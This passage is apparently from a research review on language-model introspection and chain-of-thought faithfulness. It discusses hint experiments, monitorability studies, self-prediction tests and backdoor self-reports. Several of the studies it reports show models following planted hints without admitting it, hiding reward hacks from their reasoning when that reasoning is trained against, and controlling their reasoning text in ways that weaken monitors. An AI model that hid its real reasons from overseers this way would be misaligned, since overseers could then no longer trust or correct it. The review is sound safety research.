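Some kinds of training encourage a model to monitor itself. A model trained on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers learns from its own attempts, and it will do better if it abandons a failing approach early or rechecks the steps it tends to get wrong. Comșa and Shanahan cite work by Kadavath and others in which models learned, with some success, to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. They also cite robotics research in which systems performed better when they could access their own internal states. The most capable models that Lindsey tested did best at reporting injected concepts, which would make sense if self-monitoring developed along with general ability.

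However, much of this may not require access to activations. A model can notice a failing approach by rereading its chain of thought, as it could with text written by someone else. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Huang and others, which found that language models often did worse after revising their own reasoning without outside feedback. That result predates most of the current training on long chains of thought, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

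A useful monitor might also be narrow. Claude's circuit for familiar names helps it avoid inventing facts about people it doesn't know, but there is no reason for that circuit to contain information about addition. Training might also produce a monitor that prevents wrong answers without affecting what the model says about itself, so its first-person explanations would still come from imitation. The theoretical arguments therefore make a general ability to introspect less likely than accurate reports about only some processes, where training happened to connect a monitor to what the model says about itself.

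### What should count as introspection

Researchers who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a report is introspective. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, the least demanding one, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The model's account of how it wrote the elephant poem doesn't qualify, because imitation explains the account better than a causal link does. A report of the model's temperature setting qualifies if the model correctly infers the setting from the style of its own sentence, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

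Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. A person whose temperature was taken while they slept can correctly report a fever after being shown the thermometer. A causal chain runs from their body to the report, but reading a thermometer is not introspection. Song and colleagues require the process to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue that if an outsider can get the same information with no more computation, the developer might as well use an external evaluator. In their experiments on sampling temperature, the models had no such advantage.

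Comșa and Shanahan themselves raise another difficulty. Any language model can take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start. If the original network reprocesses the transcript, it recomputes essentially the same activations it had while writing, whereas a different network computes its own. If someone then asks the new network how it got 95, it can only describe a calculation it did not perform. This suggests comparing the two networks' explanations. If they are the same, the first network's hidden states were not needed to produce the explanation.

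*Missing the Subject*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that language models lack the persistent subject that introspection requires. It also argues that the low bar for introspection fails to separate it from ordinary self-regulation, which occurs in many systems that clearly do not introspect. The second objection matters more for oversight, because a developer can use an accurate report even if the model has no persistent subject.

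*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A language model uses hidden states in every computation, including ordinary judgments such as whether a review is angry, and nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, if a user asks whether the model's answer to a question would begin with a vowel, the model could work out the answer internally and check its first letter. An outsider with only the prompt might be unable to predict the letter as well, but the model would only have answered the question early, without representing anything about its own processing. The paper therefore also requires second-order computation, which it compares to reflection in programming languages.

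The three positions differ on the paper's crude alarm, which responds only to the size of a vector. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the norm at one layer normally stays below 100, the network prints its warning whenever the norm exceeds 120, and an injected concept raises it to 150.

Comșa and Shanahan would count a correct alarm as introspective because it is accurate and the altered state caused it. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the alarm counts if the third party sees only the text and so cannot match it, but not if the third party can read the activations and calculate the norm with no more computation than the network uses. Under the account in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the alarm would not count in either case, because a network can respond to a state's size without representing it as a state.

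MYCIN, by contrast, represented its goals as goals but had no privileged access to them, because anyone with access to its goal tree could read it as easily as the program could. By Song and colleagues' definition, MYCIN therefore did not introspect, although its explanations were much more reliable than Claude's account of addition. Developers have little need for a system to introspect if they can easily inspect it themselves, but privileged access becomes valuable when outside inspection is slow, expensive or incomplete, as it is for large language models.

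The case for second-order computation is that it should keep reports accurate in new situations. The alarm would miss an alteration that left the norm below 120, and it would go off by mistake if a strange prompt raised the norm to 130. A monitor that represented tampering itself should get both cases right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests looking for this generalisation, and for signs that other parts of the network use the signal, for instance to express more doubt in an answer. Neither kind of evidence would be conclusive, because philosophers do not agree on what makes one state a representation of another.

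## Stated reasons compared with the causes of an answer

To check a stated reason, researchers need to know what caused the answer, and for a large network they usually don't. The most common workaround is to supply the cause. The experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with one thing changed in the prompt. If the answer changes, the experimenter checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the part of the prompt that changed. This tests faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons match what caused the answer.

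### Planting a cause

Most of these experiments use a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter adds a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C. That case enters the count, whereas cases where the model stays with B or moves to D do not. The measure is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = hint-changed answers whose reasons mention the hint ÷ all hint-changed answers

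In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Hints written into the prompt changed 10,276 answers. By the main method of counting, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning for 7,161 of those answers (69.7%).

Hints usually point to a wrong answer. *CRoS* (2026) tests only questions the model gets right without a hint, so that a switch to the hinted answer is hard to attribute to the model's own mistakes. It also uses open-ended questions, because with four options a model can guess the hinted one.

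*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made the method well known. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning tasks, asking the models to explain their thinking before answering. In one version, the prompt opened with several solved examples in which the right answer was always option (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

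The explanations changed to suit the new answers. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the bias, the model explained correctly that the eighteen is part of a football pitch. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf, and called the sentence implausible. A reader who saw only the second explanation would attribute the error to a gap in the model's knowledge of football.

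### Reasoning models and the six hints

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Later models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. It seemed possible that this text would be more faithful, since the model uses it to work the problem out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this idea. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

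Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. Young reused them with more explicit wording and got these rates across the 12 models:

| Kind of hint | What the experimenter puts in the prompt | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A statement that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key inside machine-readable tags | 69.9% |
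| Grader | The letter that the automatic grading system expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer supposedly taken from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted option, always in position (A) | Too few cases |

The models mentioned hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own past answers. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern helps anyone watching for misconduct, but it also means that the rate measured with one kind of hint is a poor guide to the rate for another.

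The absolute figures are less certain than they look. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double what Chen and colleagues had reported, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends heavily on how acknowledgements are counted. One of Young's two methods accepted any reasoning that matched phrases such as "the professor said", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the first method produced a rate of 97.3% and the second 53.9%.

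Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. By the stricter count, the models Young tested ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Newer models still sometimes follow a hint without saying so. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on graduate-level science questions that each model could already answer. The hint was a wrong answer in a metadata tag. The researchers counted how often each model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for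 two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

A model that often follows hints does not necessarily hide them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints the most often of the eleven models, but its reasoning mentioned them at about the average rate. GPT-5.5 followed hints only moderately often, but it was the least likely to mention them when it did. An overseer has more reason to worry about the second pattern, because a model that follows hints openly is easy to catch.

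### Adding without carrying

In a hint experiment, researchers know one cause of the model's answer and can count how often its stated reasons omit that cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had solved 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, and Anthropic's researchers recovered some of the steps in its internal computation.

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers first trained a more readable stand-in for the feed-forward parts of the model. The stand-in approximates what those parts compute using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the score of the answer, and discarded the weak links. The remaining links formed a map of the computation from the prompt to the answer.

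To find out what the features in the map stood for, the researchers had the model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for the rough size of the total shows up as a diagonal band, because the pairs along it have similar sums. A feature for "6 plus 9" shows up as a regular grid of dots, because it is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

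The map for 36 + 59 had two parallel routes. In the first, features for "about 36" and "about 60" fed a feature for totals in the low nineties. In the second, features for the exact last digits fed the "6 plus 9" feature, which fed a feature for totals ending in 5. If the first route narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the second determines it, since 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

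In column addition, the tens digit depends on any carry from the ones, so the ones must be added first. The map contains no carrying step, and the rough route doesn't need one because it estimates the whole total at once.

Maps drawn from a stand-in are only hypotheses about the original model, so the researchers tested them by suppressing or activating features in the model itself and checking whether the output changed as predicted. The results are good evidence that the two routes helped produce the answer. They do not rule out a carrying step in the part of the computation that the method misses, and they apply only to sums the model answers straight away. If Claude had written out the columns first, each digit would have become input for the next, and an explanation that described carrying might have been accurate.

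Claude's mistake about the sum also differs from those in the hint experiments, because Claude described steps that apparently never took place. Reasoning that omits the professor's opinion may still be accurate about everything it includes.

### What an omission can mean

Neither kind of study can show why the true cause is missing. The network may have lacked usable information about what influenced it, or it may have had that information but been unlikely to write it down after its training. Nisbett and Wilson faced the same uncertainty about shoppers who denied that an item's position had affected their choice.

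Sometimes the text itself rules out the first explanation. Young searched the chain of thought and the user-visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The model had just written about the hint, so it cannot have lacked access to it. But the prompt had asked it to select exactly one answer, which gave it little reason to mention the hint, and Young's description of the gap as systematic suppression seems stronger than the evidence.

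A high acknowledgement rate is useful to an overseer, but it is not evidence of privileged access, because anyone who read the prompt and saw the model pick the professor's answer would suspect the professor's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to this measure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A chain of thought has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread over many layers into a few sentences. They tested their claim on several small and medium-sized models whose reasoning had failed the hint test.

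Their strongest evidence comes from swapping texts. They took the reasoning a model had written when the prompt contained a hint, pasted it under the same question without the hint, and measured the probability of the hinted answer:

effect through the reasoning = P(hinted answer, given plain question and hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given plain question and plain reasoning)

If the reasoning had no effect on the network's answer, this difference would be zero. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the difference was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore partly caused the answer. An overseer who read it would see a step that helped lead the model to the wrong answer, but not the hint that had pushed it in that direction.

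Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, that probability rose to nearly 0.9 with sixteen samples. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning reflects the hint but doesn't always have room to mention it. However, a model with an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each try would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, by chance alone. An overseer also normally has only the one text that the model wrote before it acted. They reply that chance would not explain why the curve stayed almost flat for metadata hints. They also report that their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though two of their other tests gave the same overall result when they kept only reasoning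 with no hint-related words.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Reasoning text can be useful for oversight without being complete. To tell whether an agent is cheating on a test, an overseer needs some sign of the cheating, not a record of every influence on the agent's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring chains of thought on similar grounds, while acknowledging that this, like every other known oversight method, will miss some misbehaviour.

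A chain of thought is even more reliable on tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures came from easy hints. A model can take in "the answer is C" within a single pass, and its chain of thought may then justify a choice it has already made. But if the hint gives the answer as the option whose number is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, a model that can't work this out internally has to write down the multiplication, where an overseer can read it.

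Emmons and colleagues had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on their eleven models and mostly confirmed the result. With complex hints, the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed a hint without mentioning it fell from 38 percentage points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always mentioned doing so. The experiment can't show whether a model that ignored a complex hint was unable to decode it or was less inclined to use it after reasoning explicitly.

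How hard a hint must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much writing out the reasoning first improved each model's decoding of hints. On multiplication of large numbers, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by no more than 12, so Claude could do most of that work without writing it out. Models usually wrote out the steps even when they could have decoded a hint without doing so. However, nobody had told them to hide anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if training penalised it.

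A more serious difficulty is that a model may need to write in order to reach its answer, but not in order to be influenced. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models real diagnostic problems instead of planted hints. In one set, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without writing, so the reasoning could not have been a justification of something already decided. They then removed one detail at a time, sampled at least a thousand chains of thought for each version that entered their scores, and compared how often the model was right:

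minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) ÷ rate with the detail

If the model is right in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, then at least 20% of its correct answers with that detail depended on it ((0.50 − 0.40) ÷ 0.50). The calculation can't identify which answers were affected.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either detail. (The model often repeated the detail in a list of the patient's particulars, but the judge did not count that as use.) A further test suggests that the details mostly acted by influencing the reasoning as the model wrote it, rather than by changing the answer after the reasoning was finished. Bürger and colleagues took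 reasoning written without the detail and inserted the detail just as the model settled on its answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine note.

These results are compatible with the ones on complex hints. Decoding a hard hint takes many consecutive steps devoted to the hint, and Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to reveal influences that require such steps. A patient's sex, however, can shift the diagnosis slightly at many points without any sentence discussing it. Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to larger models or deliberate misconduct. But many of the influences that people would want to know about, such as a bias against a group of applicants, look more like the influence of a patient's sex than like that of a hint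 that takes modular arithmetic to decode.

### How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Chen and colleagues hoped that more reinforcement learning on hard problems would make reasoning more faithful, since a model that relies more on its chain of thought might state more of its reasoning there. The acknowledgement rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The team also trained models in settings that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

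Dhoot and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3, through its published stages of training. After training on example answers, it followed simple hints most often but also acknowledged them most openly. In many transcripts it worked out the right answer, noted that the planted answer key disagreed, and described switching to the key's answer. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, made it follow hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the result as its own. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further but did not restore the openness. The study covered one family of models and 100 questions.

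Training can also act on the reasoning text directly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which the process that assigned rewards had access to the chain of thought. At the start of the run, the model's reasoning left out 11.2% of its reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly), and by the end it left out 36.4%. In a comparable run without that access, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout.

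OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is the broadest study of these effects. As proxies for monitorability, it tracks how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning text looks like when asked. A model that is good at both could do more work unseen and disguise more of what it did write.

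The first quantity improves as pretraining improves. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the network's average penalty per token in bits. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the network were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the same correlation.

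Findings on how well models can control their reasoning text are less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had very little control, and that in two families of open models it fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had unusually strong control at its release, when no benchmark existed to measure it.

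OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. Its system card for Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Comparing companies is difficult. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, including faithfulness, and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omit some of them.

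The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward needs no labels and no monitor that the model could learn to evade. But it favours reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer, and such reasoning can still fail to mention that a professor suggested the answer.

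## Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

To find out whether a self-report contains anything that an overseer could not have guessed from the prompt, researchers give an observer the same evidence and compare the two, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. The observer is usually a second language model:

self-advantage = accuracy of A's predictions about A − accuracy of B's predictions about A

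If the difference is zero, A's self-reports show no privileged access, however accurate they are. The evidence given to B has to include what A learned in training. A model whose multiplication was corrected many times in training could report that it is bad at multiplication, but so could anyone who had read the corrections. A positive difference is harder to interpret, because B may be a weaker model, may have had less practice at predicting A, or may behave so differently from A that it predicts A badly.

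### Models that predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their own output if they were given a certain prompt, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then gave the model that prompt in a separate conversation and checked the prediction. They asked about a property of the output because a model could produce the output itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the prompt. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

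Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts held out of training. For example, they might train a model to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia text, then ask it the same question about lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

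To create the observer, they fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy about itself | Accuracy of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by one being the better predictor in general. More examples would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, beat its observer by only 0.8 percentage points.

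In a follow-up, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o now behaved differently, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This change in its predictions is some evidence of grounding, because a model that had only memorised facts about itself in the earlier training should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

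The advantage disappeared on questions closer to those a developer would want to ask. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. They learned to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but observers learned this too. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. The training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

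Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would explain both the successes and the failures on long outputs. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The network may work out the continuation, "Fuji", in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. The model can work out a single word in one pass through the network, but not a film review, because each word of the review depends on earlier words that the model has not yet written.

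*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts these results as privileged access but not as second-order computation, because a model that simulates itself is only answering the prompt early. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability has no practical use yet, since a developer could run the model on the prompt instead.

### A more similar observer

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data, so each may predict the other badly for reasons unrelated to introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair observer must be nearly identical to the model it predicts. They tested 21 open models, including twins, which have the same design but started training from different random weights.

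Their first experiment used pairs of sentences in which a small change makes one ungrammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P(answer "1") − log P(answer "2")

A model's direct preference between two sentences comes from the probabilities it assigns to them as text, and its stated preference comes from its reply to a question such as which is the better English sentence. If the model used its own probabilities to answer, its stated preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with its twin's.

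The researchers found no such difference. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was weak, never above 0.25. One model's answers predicted another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. The result was the same when the researchers asked the models which of two words better continued a text, even for strings of random words, where the models had no correct answer to agree on. The models had understood the task, since they answered the grammar questions well. Those with at least 70 billion parameters scored higher when judged by their answers than by their direct probabilities.

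This weakens Binder and colleagues' evidence without refuting it. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did poorly before such training. The grammar questions were about English, not the model, so a model that answered from general knowledge of grammar was doing what the question asked. The follow-up with changed behaviour comes closer to comparing nearly identical models, since it used two very similar versions of GPT-4o, and the predictions matched the new version's behaviour better. But that experiment did not control for the remaining difference between the two versions.

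The temperature experiments that supported the cost-based definition of introspection used the same kind of comparison. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The sentence had to be factual, crazy or neither, and about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged the temperature behind one another's sentences as accurately as they judged their own, and did no better than chance at either.

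Temperature is a poor test of introspection, though. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network could infer the setting only from how unlikely the chosen tokens were. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report states that its network does represent.

### Whether models know what they know

Self-knowledge has a more practical use when a model has to judge whether it can answer a question. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives itself an 80% chance. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, and also compared the models with observers. Binder and colleagues describe the results of that comparison, which used models at the level of GPT-3, as mixed but generally positive.

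Good calibration does not require privileged access. Questions about obscure people are hard for almost any model, and an observer can tell that the people are obscure. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a 1997 finding by Koriat that people may likewise judge what they will remember by how familiar it seems, without access to the memory itself. Claude's circuit for familiar names relies on a similar cue.

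Binder and colleagues tested calibration by asking models how their own answers would vary, which makes such cues less useful. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Their fine-tuning had used only the most likely answer to each prompt, so it contained no such percentages. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties of its output. Simulation could also explain the result, if the network works out its range of likely answers and not just the top one.

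### Labels computed from a model's own activations

Other researchers have asked models to report on their activations directly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a method called neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. The version for language models works as follows:

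1. Run the model on short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts, and record the average activation vector x at one layer for each sentence.
2. Choose a direction w and compute the score w · x.
3. Give the label 1 to sentences with high scores and 0 to those with low scores.
4. Show the model a series of sentences with their labels, without explaining the labels, and ask it to label a new sentence.

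One of the directions came from a linear probe that separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ordered from most variation to least. Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the early components than on the later ones. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations, but did not claim that the method reveals any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

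They also found that models could shift their scores when asked to, which would make it harder to detect misconduct from activations. The effect was much smaller when the researchers fixed the sentence in advance. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that writes its own sentences can raise its score just by working out from the conversation which sentences score highly.

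A less obvious quantity to report on comes from Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models questions that came with a false claim, for instance that the ice hockey player Jari Kurri plays soccer. While the model reasoned about its answer, its activations might represent both hockey and soccer. To measure how strongly they represented each, the researchers took activation vectors from many layers and positions and inserted them, one at a time, into a new run of the same model. In that run the model was continuing the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the vector replaced the one for "x". If the continuation mentioned soccer, the vector counted as containing soccer:

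belief dominance of soccer = vectors that lead to a mention of soccer ÷ all vectors tested

If 30 of 100 vectors lead to a mention, the dominance score is 0.3. The researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label others. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B chose the correct label 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also had the two models predict each other's labels. On 356 questions where the models' scores differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. In a separate test, the researchers inserted activations that represented the false answer, without changing the text. Gemma then predicted a high score for that answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%, whereas inserting an unrelated belief had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that this result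 doesn't establish monitoring. The insertion changes what the network represents about the question, and ordinary processing of that content could change the label.

### How much the input alone can predict

Researchers compute these labels from activations, but the network computes its activations from the text, so the text may be enough to predict the labels. For example, if immoral sentences mostly have the label 0, a model can learn to sort sentences by morality, as it would learn any other classification from examples.

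*Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by repeating Ji-An and colleagues' task but randomly shuffling the moral and immoral labels before fitting the probe. The probe still defined a direction, and a system with access to its own activations could in principle report each sentence's score along it. But the direction no longer corresponded to anything in the text, and accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always guessing the more common label. A few hundred examples may be too few to identify one direction among thousands of dimensions, so the paper repeated the test with enough examples on a model that accepts longer prompts and found a similar result.

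For the other labels, the paper used linear probes trained on input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer processes them. An embedding depends only on the token, so it contains no information about how the network processed the sentence. For the first principal component, these probes matched or beat Llama's own predictions with the same number of examples. For belief dominance, the probes received only the embeddings of two names, such as "Jari Kurri" and "soccer", without the question or the false claim.

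| Model and answer | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The comparison shows that the two names contain enough information to reach the models' accuracy. It doesn't show that a probe is better at the task, because the probes learned from 450 questions while the models saw 30. The paper suggests that the probes may be relying on how common each name is, since models recall facts about common names more reliably.

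Success at these tasks is therefore no longer evidence of privileged access, but the controls do not prove that the models lack it. A model may have used its activations even though the text would have been enough, and its accuracy would be the same either way. The shuffled labels are better evidence that models lack access, but only access to an arbitrary direction. People can't report the activity of a random set of their neurons either, but they may still know what they are thinking about. The paper says that a better version of these tests could still demonstrate privileged access.

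The input-only probes also do not fully explain why Llama and Gemma each predicted their own labels better than the other's. A learner that relied only on the names should have predicted both sets of labels about equally well. However, Gemma had the more extreme score in all 356 cases, so the advantage might come from each model's general tendency to guess certain labels.

Altering a model's activations while keeping the text the same is a stronger test. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that some models also report tampering when only the prompt has pushed them towards a concept.

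Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, at every turn of 100 conversations. Linear probes measured activation patterns associated with writing in each of these ways. Even where the ratings were reliably related to the probe readings from before the question, those readings explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while readings taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating typically shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. A developer who wants to know what state a model was in during a conversation may therefore get a rating that mostly reflects its state after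 the question.

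## Training a model and then asking it what it learned

A model's rating of its own focus can't be checked, because nobody knows how focused the model is. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about a property they trained into the model. They fine-tune the model until it has the property, check that it behaves accordingly, and then ask it about the property in a new conversation. The training examples show the property without naming it, and the new conversation contains none of the model's earlier choices, so the model can't find the answer in the conversation.

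### Reports that nobody trained

Jan Betley and colleagues made this design well known in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned some models to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and others to write code with security holes. None of the training examples described the model, yet the models afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking or said their code was insecure. The researchers also tested backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Models could sometimes correctly report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not state the trigger. Shen and colleagues later trained models with backdoors to state their triggers.

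Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the work on gambles and insecure code with open models. The models' self-descriptions matched their training in 100% of answers about risk and 82% about code. Instead of fine-tuning the original models, they then added one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer. With the best vectors, the figures were 100% for risk and 87% for code.

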